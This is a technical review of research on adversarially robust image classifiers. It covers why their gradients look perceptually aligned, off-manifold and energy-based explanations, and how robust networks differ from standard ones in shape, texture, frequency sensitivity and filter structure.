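Specialised generators have long been better at producing images than a classifier alone, but a classifier's gradients remain useful for steering them. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains a robust classifier for this purpose, following a 2023 proposal by Kawar and colleagues. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust ImageNet networks to find realistic changes to an image that would alter a classifier's decision.

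### Which kinds of robustness suffice

Adversarial training uses gradient-based attacks, so aligned gradients could be a side effect of the attacks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over noisy copies of an image. They maximised the average score of a target class $t$,

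$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[s_t(x+\eta)\big],$$

and estimated its gradient from 20 noisy copies at each step. The underlying ResNet-50 had trained on noisy ImageNet photographs but not on attacks. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a limit of 40, the search produced images that resembled the target class, as it did with an adversarially trained network.

Averaging explains part of this, because inconsistent patterns tend to cancel, as they do under random shifts. The noise at this setting has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, nearly five times the limit on the search. Training on noisy images could also have removed fine patterns from the network itself, and the main experiment does not separate the two effects.

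With noise of $\sigma = 1$, the search tended to produce one coherent object, but with $\sigma = 0.25$ it scattered features of the class over the image. Even at $\sigma = 0.5$, many images lacked overall structure. A picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes.

Gradients can also become aligned with very little adversarial training. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The gradient maps of all the robust networks followed the object, and large perturbations turned cats into dogs and frogs into deer. The table gives the networks' accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack.

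| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Under attack, 4/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that even networks without high robustness can have aligned gradients. This is true at the usual test budget of 8/255, but at a test budget of 4/255, the network trained with a budget of 1/255 is still far more robust than the standard one. The results therefore show that a little robustness is enough for alignment and need not lower clean accuracy, but they don't show that alignment can occur without robustness.

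Small budgets also gave the best results on some other tasks. A network trained on photographs of house numbers classified 53.98% of MNIST digits correctly after standard training, 75.99% with a budget of 1/255 and 69.25% with 8/255. On the task of drawing a box around a bird of known species, the smallest of three budgets raised accuracy from 60.37% to 77.93%, while the largest raised it only to 69.93%.

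Constraining the network can also align its gradients. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the output can change by at most the distance the input moves. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that such networks, trained with a loss from optimal transport theory, have gradients that point towards the closest real example of another class. Following these gradients also gives convincing visualisations of features. Together with the smoothing result, this makes it unlikely that alignment is peculiar to PGD training.

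### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robustness aligns gradients, aligning the gradients might also make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by adding a gradient term to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}(x,y) + \lambda\sum_c \Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x s_c(x),\, g(x,c)\big)\Big].$$

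The vector $g(x,c)$ is a target direction that should make image $x$ look more like class $c$. The cosine compares only directions, so the term does not reward small gradients. The classifier never trains on perturbed images.

Nobody knows the correct target directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest targets point from $x$ towards a reference image $r_c$, so that $g(x,c) = r_c - x$. The reference was either one arbitrary photograph of the class, the average of all its training images, or its closest photograph to $x$. The better targets came from diffusion models, which estimate the *score function* $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, the direction in which an image becomes more probable fastest. (This score is unrelated to a class score.) By Bayes' rule,

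$$\nabla_x \log p(c\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid c) - \nabla_x \log p(x),$$

so subtracting the general score function from the one for class $c$ gives the direction that makes the class more probable. Ganz and colleagues computed both at a medium noise level. With too little noise the two are nearly identical, and with too much they have little to do with the image.

They tested the networks with AutoAttack. In the table, the ℓ2 budget is 0.5, and the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for STL. STL has only 5,000 training images, each 96 × 96 pixels.

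| Network and dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ2 attack | Under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Target: one photograph | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Target: class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Target: diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
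| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Target: one photograph | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Target: diffusion model | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |
| ResNet-18, STL | Standard | 82.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
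| ResNet-18, STL | Target: diffusion model | 74.79% | 65.96% | 43.53% |
| ResNet-18, STL | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 54.99% | 46.04% | 23.33% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Standard | 74.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Target: diffusion model | 55.94% | 29.25% | 8.24% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 58.05% | 30.51% | 8.03% |

Every set of targets produced robustness that standard training does not, but the comparison with adversarial training is mixed. Aligned training did much better on the transformer and on STL, where adversarial training did badly. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, however, it lost 15 points of clean accuracy, while adversarial training lost 7 to 11. With the ℓ2 budget doubled to 1.0, aligned training had 30.43% accuracy, compared with 18.81% for ℓ2 adversarial training. With the ℓ∞ budget doubled, its accuracy fell to 1.92%.

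Adding the gradient term to adversarial training also improved robustness. With the ℓ2 version, accuracy rose from 60.82% to 61.73% under ℓ2 attack and from 19.63% to 23.52% under ℓ∞ attack, while clean accuracy fell by 1.25 points.

Whether *perceptual* alignment caused the robustness is less certain. A gradient that points from every picture towards the same photograph of a dog hardly matches what people see as relevant, yet the ResNet reached 46.63% with such targets. One possible reason is that $r_c - x$ is the exact gradient of $-\frac{1}{2}\|x - r_c\|_2^2$. A classifier with these scores would choose the nearest reference image, which small perturbations rarely change. The robustness may therefore come partly from gradients that vary smoothly between images. The transformer results suggest that better targets matter too, since diffusion targets raised its ℓ2 robustness from about 15%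 to 61%. However, diffusion models learn from noisy images, so the classifier may learn about perturbed images indirectly through these targets.

A simple formula shows how the direction of a gradient affects robustness. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses it in arguing that classifiers with suitably aligned gradients are robust. The ℓ2 distance from an image $x$ to a linear decision boundary $W\cdot x + \alpha = 0$ is

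$$\frac{|W\cdot x + \alpha|}{\|W\|_2}.$$

Only the component of $W$ along $x$ contributes to $W \cdot x$, but every component adds to the length $\|W\|_2$ in the denominator. When $\alpha = 0$, adding a component at right angles to $x$ therefore brings the boundary closer to $x$ without changing the score.

### Off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju used this intuition about wasted components to explain aligned gradients in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). They make the common assumption that natural images lie near a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has colour values. Any small change to an image $x$ on this surface can be split into an on-manifold part, which runs along the surface and leads to other natural images, and an off-manifold part, which is at right angles to the surface and leads to images that do not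 occur in nature.

Let $P$ be the projection onto the on-manifold directions and $P^\perp$ the projection onto the rest. The off-manifold share of a function's response to random noise $u$ is

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+P^\perp u)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]},$$

and the off-manifold share of its gradient is

$$\rho_2 = \frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P\,\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}.$$

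A function is off-manifold robust if $\rho_1$ is small, and its gradient is on-manifold aligned if $\rho_2$ is small. Srinivas and colleagues prove that $\rho_1 = \rho_2$ in the limit of small Gaussian noise.

The function $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ has gradient $(3,1)$. If all the data lie on the $x_1$ axis, the off-manifold part of the gradient is $(0,1)$, so $\rho_2 = 1/(9+1) = 1/10$. Adding independent noise $u_1$ and $u_2$, each of variance $\sigma^2$, to the two coordinates changes $f$ by $3u_1 + u_2$, whose mean square is $10\sigma^2$. The off-manifold noise alone changes $f$ by $u_2$, whose mean square is $\sigma^2$, so $\rho_1 = 1/10$ as well.

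The proof repeats the linear example's calculation for a general function. For small noise, $f(x+u)-f(x)$ is approximately $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$, whose mean square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2$. This approximation is exact for linear functions at any noise size, but it can fail for curved functions when the noise is large. For $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2^3$ at the origin, the gradient has no off-manifold part, so $\rho_2 = 0$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $\rho_1$ is 0.0002, but with $\sigma = 1$ it is 0.625.

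The theorem connects two descriptions of a network but does not establish which networks fit them. It explains aligned gradients only if robust training reduces the off-manifold share and on-manifold gradients look meaningful to people.

### Why training would remove the off-manifold part

Adversarial training and related methods penalise sensitivity equally in all directions, so it is not obvious why they should affect off-manifold directions more. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the classification loss creates the difference, because a network needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell classes apart but can lose its off-manifold sensitivity without making more mistakes on the data.

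The two-dimensional example shows this directly. Suppose $f(x) = ax_1 + bx_2$ has to predict $3x_1$, the data still lie on the $x_1$ axis, and $x_1$ has mean square 1. Training with a penalty on the squared gradient minimises

$$(a-3)^2 + \lambda(a^2+b^2).$$

Without the penalty, nothing in the data affects $b$. If $b$ starts at 1, it stays there, and training ends with $3x_1 + x_2$. Any positive $\lambda$ drives $b$ to 0, while $a$ becomes $3/(1+\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 leaves $a$ at 2.73, close to the correct value, but setting it to 2 reduces $a$ to 1 and ruins the predictions.

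This argument is a proof for linear models on data in a linear subspace. For deep networks, it only suggests the same behaviour, and Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory for that case.

### The best possible classifier and the signal manifold

The data manifold includes changes that have nothing to do with the class, such as a different background behind the same dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a *signal*, the pixels that carry information about the label, and a *distractor*, whose distribution is the same for every class. They argue that a Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true probability of every class for every image, has gradients only on the signal. Such a classifier satisfies

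$$\nabla_x \log p(y{=}i\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid y{=}i) - \sum_j p(y{=}j\mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x\mid y{=}j).$$

If the distractor contributes the same term $d$ to every class's gradient, the formula gives $d - \sum_j p(y{=}j\mid x)\,d = 0$, because the probabilities add up to 1.

This step needs a stronger assumption than the definition provides. Suppose an object's brightness is its class label (+1 or −1) plus the strength of the lighting, and the background's brightness is the strength of the lighting alone. The background has the same distribution for both classes, so it counts as a distractor. Yet the best classifier subtracts the background's brightness from the object's to correct for the lighting, so its gradient is as large on the background as on the object. The theorem holds if the distractor adds no information about the class once the signal is known.

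| Step in the explanation | Status |
|---|---|
| For small noise, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are equal | Proved |
| The gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold | Proved, under the stronger assumption about distractors |
| Gradients look aligned to people if and only if they lie on the signal manifold | Hypothesis |
| Robust networks are off-manifold robust relative to the signal manifold | Hypothesis for deep networks, with experimental support |

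The claim about human perception is doubtful for another reason. Using mislabelled images, Ilyas and colleagues showed that some fine patterns, invisible to people, predict the class of new photographs. These patterns are signal by definition, so a Bayes-optimal classifier would use them, and its gradients might still look noisy. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate classifier is not robust at all. Robust training may therefore produce clean gradients partly by discarding signal that people cannot see.

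### Measuring alignment, and three regimes of robustness

To measure off-manifold robustness, Srinivas and colleagues needed to estimate the manifold. For CIFAR-10, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and then rebuilds it. The on-manifold directions are those in which the rebuilt image moves when the 128 numbers change. The other 2,944 dimensions count as off-manifold, so a gradient spread evenly over all directions would have 96% of its squared length in them.

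They also needed a standard for what an aligned gradient looks like. A Bayes-optimal classifier's gradients are not available, so they used the score function of a diffusion model,

$$\nabla_x \log p(x,\sigma) = \frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2},$$

where $D(x,\sigma)$ is the model's denoised version of an image with noise level $\sigma$. They compared this with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, a distance that agrees well with human judgements of similarity.

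The experiments used ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, with noise or with PGD. As the strength of each method increased, the networks passed through the same stages:

- **Weak robustness.** The network is accurate but more sensitive to off-manifold than to on-manifold noise, and its gradients look noisy.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Off-manifold sensitivity has fallen below on-manifold sensitivity, which has hardly changed. The network is still accurate, and its gradients are most similar to the score function.
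- **Excessive robustness.** On-manifold sensitivity falls too. Accuracy drops steeply, and the gradients lose their resemblance to the score function.

On a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet, similarity to the score function also rose and then fell as PGD training became stronger. The peak fits the results of Aggarwal and colleagues, whose networks did best on other tasks when trained with small or medium budgets. It also matches the penalty example, where $b$ disappears first and the useful weight $a$ shrinks later.

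In another experiment, Srinivas and colleagues tested the distinction between signal and distractor by placing a fixed letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit. The letter was unrelated to the label. They then added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger. This is direct evidence for the hypothesis, but the task is very simple and the distractor never changes shape.

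Neither main measurement fits the theory exactly. An autoencoder that compresses each image to 128 numbers loses much fine detail, whether or not that detail helps to predict the class, so some of what is measured as "off-manifold" may just be fine detail. The score function covers the whole image, including the background, but the theory predicts gradients only on the signal. The difference between two score functions, which Ganz and colleagues used, would be a closer substitute for a Bayes-optimal gradient.

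### A classifier's scores as a density

Another explanation is that a robust classifier partly learns how probable images are, as a generative model does. The *energy-based* account treats the class scores as an unnormalised density over images and labels together:

$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{s_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_c e^{s_c(x)}}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the total probability 1 and would take far too much computation to calculate. Dividing the two formulas gives the classifier's usual probabilities $p(y\mid x)$, so any classifier can be interpreted this way. The *energy* of an image is $E(x) = -\log\sum_c e^{s_c(x)}$, which is low for images with high density.

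Since $Z$ does not depend on the image, $\nabla_x s_y(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x,y)$. If the density is accurate, raising a class score moves the image towards more probable images of that class. This would explain why Santurkar and colleagues could generate images with a classifier.

Ordinary training gives no reason to expect an accurate density. Class scores of 5 and 2 give the first class a probability of 95%. Scores of 105 and 102 give the same probability but imply a density $e^{100}$ times as high. More generally, adding any function $h(x)$ to every class score leaves all the class probabilities unchanged but adds $\nabla h(x)$ to every score's gradient. As *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* recounts, Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that the gradients of a standard classifier can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.

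That paper suggests that robust classifiers resist such changes because the attacks used to train them depend on the gradients. This is plausible for the gradient of the loss, which adversarial training controls around each image, but it does not follow for the gradients of the class scores. Adding $h(x)$ to every class score also leaves the adversarial loss unchanged, so some other property of the network or its training must keep the class-score gradients meaningful.

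Adversarial training resembles the training of energy-based models, which lowers the energy of training images and raises it elsewhere. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) gives adversarial examples as a case of low-density images whose energy should be high. Adversarial training also searches near the data for images that the network handles badly, but it corrects their class probabilities rather than their energy.

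Evidence for a connection comes from networks that learn images and labels together. Grathwohl and colleagues reported in 2019 that training a classifier as an energy-based model made it more robust to attacks. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) reports a smaller gain for a network that both classifies images and removes noise from them. These results show that learning a density can produce robustness, but the account needs to explain why robustness would lead a network to learn a density. The similarity that Srinivas and colleagues measured between robust gradients and a diffusion model's score function is more direct evidence, although a network that becomes too robust loses this similarity.

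The energy-based and off-manifold accounts are compatible, since the score function near a manifold also contains information about where natural images lie. But they differ on backgrounds, where a density over whole images should have gradients and a classifier that uses only the signal should not. Similarity to a diffusion model's score function cannot settle which account is right, because Srinivas and colleagues used that function as a stand-in for the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier.

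### Evidence from 2026

Model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct people's faces or other training data from a trained network, often follow input gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that these gradients generally had more recognisable structure in more robust target networks. It suggests the signal manifold as one possible explanation for why robust networks leak more. The comparison is mostly visual, and because the paper normalises the gradients, it cannot show whether their size also matters.

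*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) found little evidence that robust networks learn where natural images lie. It studied a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to a class. If robust networks had learned this, the main directions of the set should match those in which photographs vary. The paper measured the match by the average cosine of the angles between the two sets of directions. Standard networks scored no better than chance, and the most robust networks scored only slightly better.

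This is consistent with the gradient maps, because a network can respond sensibly to small changes around real photographs and still accept a vast number of meaningless inputs elsewhere. But it is hard to reconcile with the broader claim that robust networks have learned the shape of the natural-image manifold. The evidence for on-manifold gradients comes from images close to the data, while generation and inversion often begin far from it. Neither theory therefore fully explains why those searches end in recognisable pictures.

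## Shape, texture, scale and filters in robust and standard networks

Gradient ascent produces larger and cleaner patterns on robust networks than on standard ones, so in 2019 several groups tested whether the two kinds of network also classify photographs differently. They usually concluded that robust networks rely on shape and standard networks on texture. Shape means an object's outline and the arrangement of its parts, while texture means a local pattern, such as fur, that looks much the same in any small patch. This conclusion fits some tests well, but contrast, colour and background also matter.

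### Removing texture or shape

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) tested ResNet-18s on photographs altered in three ways, all absent from their training data.

- **Stylising** repaints a photograph in the style of a random painting, which replaces its textures but keeps the large outlines.
- **Saturation** pushes every colour value towards 0 or 1, which removes fine shading and sharpens edges.
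- **Patch-shuffling** cuts the photograph into a grid and rearranges the pieces, which destroys outlines but keeps textures.

Saturation at level $p$ changes a colour value $v$ to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}.$$

Level 2 leaves the image unchanged. At level 8, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at level 1,024 it becomes 0.998.

The table gives results on Caltech-256, a dataset of 257 object categories. Apart from clean accuracy, each figure covers only images that the network classified correctly before the images were altered. The underfitted network is a control that was trained on ordinary images but reached only about the same clean accuracy as the robust networks.

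| Network | Clean accuracy | Stylised | Saturated, level 1,024 | Shuffled, 2 × 2 | Shuffled, 4 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.32% | 16.83% | 20.03% | 84.76% | 51.50% |
| Underfitted | 69.04% | 9.75% | 23.08% | 75.59% | 33.41% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 79.11% | 22.07% | 34.80% | 78.11% | 35.03% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.41% | 19.75% | 51.91% | 58.13% | 20.14% |

The robust network with the largest budget did more than twice as well as the underfitted one on stylised and saturated images, so low clean accuracy cannot explain those results. It may explain part of the shuffling result. With a 4 × 4 grid, the robust network scored 31 points below the standard one, and the underfitted network scored 18 points below. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, the underfitted network scored only 1 point below the standard one in the same test, and the robust network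 scored 9 points below.

The network with the smallest ℓ∞ budget did slightly better on stylised images than the one with the largest, but much worse on saturated images. This suggests that the two texture tests don't measure a single preference for shape, because if they did, they should rank the networks in the same order.

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran similar tests on full ImageNet with three architectures, each in a standard version and a robust version with an ℓ2 budget of 3. They used only photographs that both versions classified correctly before the change. Each cell gives the standard network's accuracy, then the robust network's.

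| Test images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled patches (mean of three grids) | 34.59% / 16.92% | 49.74% / 31.15% | 58.04% / 34.46% |
| Stylised | 6.31% / 9.11% | 13.74% / 12.54% | 10.68% / 15.62% |
| Pure black and white | 20.08% / 35.25% | 43.48% / 44.55% | 16.96% / 53.89% |
| Silhouettes | 7.72% / 9.30% | 10.17% / 24.12% | 3.95% / 22.30% |

Shuffling hurt all three robust networks more than the standard ones. The robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the standard one on stylised images and barely better on black-and-white ones, although Chen and colleagues write that the robust networks did better on every set without texture. The ResNet-50 gained the most, but its robust version still recognised fewer than a quarter of the silhouettes, which contain only shape. Some of those silhouettes may be poor, because a segmentation network drew them.

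### When shape and texture disagree

The cue-conflict dataset, which Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019, contains images whose shape and texture suggest different classes. One image might show a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, so that "cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. Chen and colleagues found that, on 1,200 such images, robust networks gave the shape answer 67% of the time on average, compared with 25% for standard networks. These percentages exclude images for which a network gave neither answer, which made up 27% to 44% of the set, depending on the network.

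Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that this dataset is a poor measure of shape bias. They give several reasons:

- Many of its images are hard to recognise. In a study with 88 participants, agreement on the textures was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.
- A ratio hides how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%.
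- The usual scoring considers only a few of the 1,000 classes, so a network can get credit for an answer it would not have given.

The replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, presents one cue at a time. Its 6,000 images cover ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as brain coral. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank of the correct label among all the network's answers, so a correct first choice scores 1 and a correct second choice scores 1/2.

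Kim and colleagues compared a baseline ResNet-50 with 12 adversarially trained ones. The cue-conflict images indicated a strong shift towards shape ($p = 0.00005$), but REFINED-BIAS showed no significant shift in either direction ($p = 0.489$). Adversarial training did not increase sensitivity to shape or texture.

This seriously challenges the 67% figure but does not settle the question. Kim and colleagues assumed in advance that adversarial training should favour neither cue, then counted agreement with this assumption as evidence for their benchmark. A non-significant result from 12 networks with different budgets also does not rule out an effect. The two benchmarks measure different things, because a network can recognise both cues equally well in isolation and still follow shape when they conflict.

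The kind of texture may also matter. Kim and colleagues chose textures, such as honeycomb, that stay recognisable in patches of different sizes, and these often have large, high-contrast elements. A robust network that ignores the fine texture of fur might still recognise a honeycomb. If so, the scale of a pattern would matter more than whether it counts as shape or texture.

Kim and colleagues also tested newer architectures, but only with ordinary training. Swin and CMT, which combine local details in stages, were more sensitive to shape than a plain vision transformer. All the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models they tested, which were trained on very large image collections, preferred shape on REFINED-BIAS, so a preference for shape does not require adversarial training.

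### Large patterns and strong edges

In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) trained AlexNets and ResNet-50s on ImageNet against a one-step attack with a small ℓ∞ budget of 0.005, about 1.3/255. Images that maximised channels in the robust networks showed larger structures than those from the standard networks and lacked the small specks of colour seen in the standard networks' images.

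They then removed detail from test photographs with Gaussian blur and median filtering. Gaussian blur smears every edge, strong or weak. A median filter replaces each colour value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which deletes an isolated bright pixel but leaves a long boundary between dark and light almost unchanged. Both networks lost accuracy under blur, and the gap between them stayed about the same. The robust network became more accurate than the standard one under repeated median filtering. Itazuri and colleagues concluded that robust networks depend on strong edges such as silhouettes.

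Itazuri and colleagues' colour test does not fit a pure preference for shape. They mirrored each colour value around the dataset's average, which made light areas dark and changed each hue to roughly its opposite but left every outline in place. Accuracy fell from 75.84% to 32.36% for the standard ResNet-50 and from 71.52% to 23.26% for the robust one. The robust network therefore kept only 33% of its accuracy, compared with 43% for the standard one, although Itazuri and colleagues treat the losses as similar. The robust AlexNet also did worse than its standard counterpart, at 7.97% against 13.18%.

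### Spatial frequencies and corrupted images

Spatial frequency is another measure of scale, low for broad patterns and high for fine ones. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) mapped a network's sensitivity to each frequency. They added a single wave of fixed ℓ2 norm to test images, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for every wave.

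On CIFAR-10, with waves of length 4, the standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest. When the researchers added random noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as the robust one. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same trade-off for another WideResNet. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) notes that Tsuzuku and Sato also found robust networks sensitive to low-frequency noise.

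Filtering the images gave an even larger difference. In Zhang and Zhu's tests on Caltech-256 photographs without their high frequencies, the standard network scored 15.8% and a robust one 71.1%. With only the high frequencies left, the standard network scored 16.5% and the robust one 3.6%. The first gap seems too large to come from frequency preference alone, since blur also removes high frequencies and gave Itazuri's robust networks no such advantage. A sharp frequency cut-off leaves ripples around edges, which may have lowered the standard network's accuracy. Itazuri's networks also had a small training budget, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

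The same imbalance appears with ordinary image damage. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C contain test images with noise, blur, weather and other corruptions at five levels of severity. The table combines results from Yin and colleagues for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and from Chen and colleagues for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, robust |
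|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.26% | 87.25% | 100% (by selection) | 100% (by selection) |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% | 41.42% | 43.61% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% | 24.92% | 50.93% |
| Pixelation | 73.17% | 85.31% | 71.14% | 83.83% |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 87.05% | 90.99% | 79.99% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | 64.46% | 3.72% |
| Low contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | 61.50% | 3.40% |

Robust networks do better than standard networks when a corruption mainly affects fine detail, and worse on fog, which mostly changes low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the robust network also scores lower on low-contrast images, but the gap is no larger than its lower clean accuracy would predict. On ImageNet, where both networks are tested on images they classified correctly before corruption, the robust one fails almost completely on fog and low contrast.

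Robust networks' failures on fog and low contrast are the best evidence against the summary that they see shape. A person can still make out a dog's outline in fog, and lowering the contrast doesn't move any edges. The training objective may explain the failures. At a tenth of the original contrast, the difference across an edge between values of 0.3 and 0.7 shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 4/255 can close 0.031 of that gap by darkening the bright side and brightening the dark side. Adversarial training therefore teaches a network to disregard differences of about this size, including those that form an outline. It is more accurate to say that robust networks use large patterns with strong contrast than to say that they use shape.

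Frequency does not explain everything either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. They suggest that networks learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images contain much more low-frequency information.

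Yin and colleagues also found that adversarial perturbations against the standard network were spread evenly across frequencies, while those against the robust network were concentrated in the low frequencies, as photographs are. They suggest that this is why the robust network's gradients look meaningful, since the Fourier method for visualising standard networks also favours low frequencies. Their suggestion fits the smoothness of the pictures but doesn't explain the recognisable animals in them, because low frequencies alone would give smooth blobs.

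### What individual units detect

Chen and colleagues used NetDissect to find out what single channels respond to. NetDissect compares a channel's activation map with regions that people have labelled in the same image. To score the match, it divides the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover. It then labels each channel with the best-scoring of about 1,400 concepts, which include objects, parts, textures and colours.

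Adversarial training shifted channels towards simpler concepts. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. The robust AlexNet lost 30 dog detectors, 13 cat detectors and 11 person detectors, and gained 40 for sky and 12 for ceilings. Each of its channels responded to 22.43 concepts on average, compared with 26.07 in the standard AlexNet.

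Robust networks have more texture detectors than standard networks but rely less on texture. Chen and colleagues examined this apparent contradiction by switching off one channel at a time and counting how many cue-conflict images the network then classified differently. In the standard AlexNet, switching off a texture channel changed nearly twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the robust AlexNet, it changed about equal numbers of both. NetDissect labels a channel with its best match from a fixed set of concepts, which does not show how the network uses the channel. For example, a channel labelled "spiralled" can help to recognise a clock or a car wheel by its round outline.

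The shift towards simple detectors also occurs without adversarial training. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised ImageNet showed the same shift and gave the shape answer 81% of the time. After further training on ordinary photographs, it gave the texture answer 80% of the time, and many of its object detectors returned. Simple detectors may therefore result from any training that makes fine texture unreliable.

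The NetDissect results also weaken the impression that robust units represent objects. The optimised images from robust networks often showed stripes or limbs, which is consistent with units that represent colours, textures and simple parts. The choice of layers also matters, because NetDissect covered channels throughout each network, while Engstrom and colleagues visualised only the last representation.

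### Filters and weights

Chen and colleagues also measured the total variation of the filters' weights, which is lower for smoother filters. Adversarial training reduced the average from 110.20 to 63.59 in AlexNet and from 36.53 to 22.79 in GoogLeNet. In the ResNet-50, the average rose slightly, from 18.35 to 19.96, although the first layer became smoother.

A smooth filter averages neighbouring pixels, so random noise partly cancels. In the robust AlexNet, noise in the input hardly changed the smoothness of the first layer's activation maps, and accuracy under Gaussian noise was 55.95%, compared with 10.79% for the standard AlexNet. But smooth filters do not guarantee resistance to noise. The robust GoogLeNet also had smoother filters, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 26.56%, compared with 56.36% for the standard GoogLeNet.

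The largest comparison of weights is in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022). The paper compares the 3 × 3 filters of 71 robust networks from RobustBench, which cover 13 architectures, with those of standard networks of the same architectures. The robust networks alone contain about 616 million such filters.

A 3 × 3 filter consists of nine numbers, so principal component analysis can describe every filter as a mixture of nine basic patterns. The main pattern accounted for 67% of the variation between filters in standard networks, but only 39% in robust networks. Robust networks also had fewer filters with weights close to zero, and their filters overlapped less with one another. The differences were largest in the deepest layers, where many standard filters looked like simple blurs, while robust ones had more varied structure.

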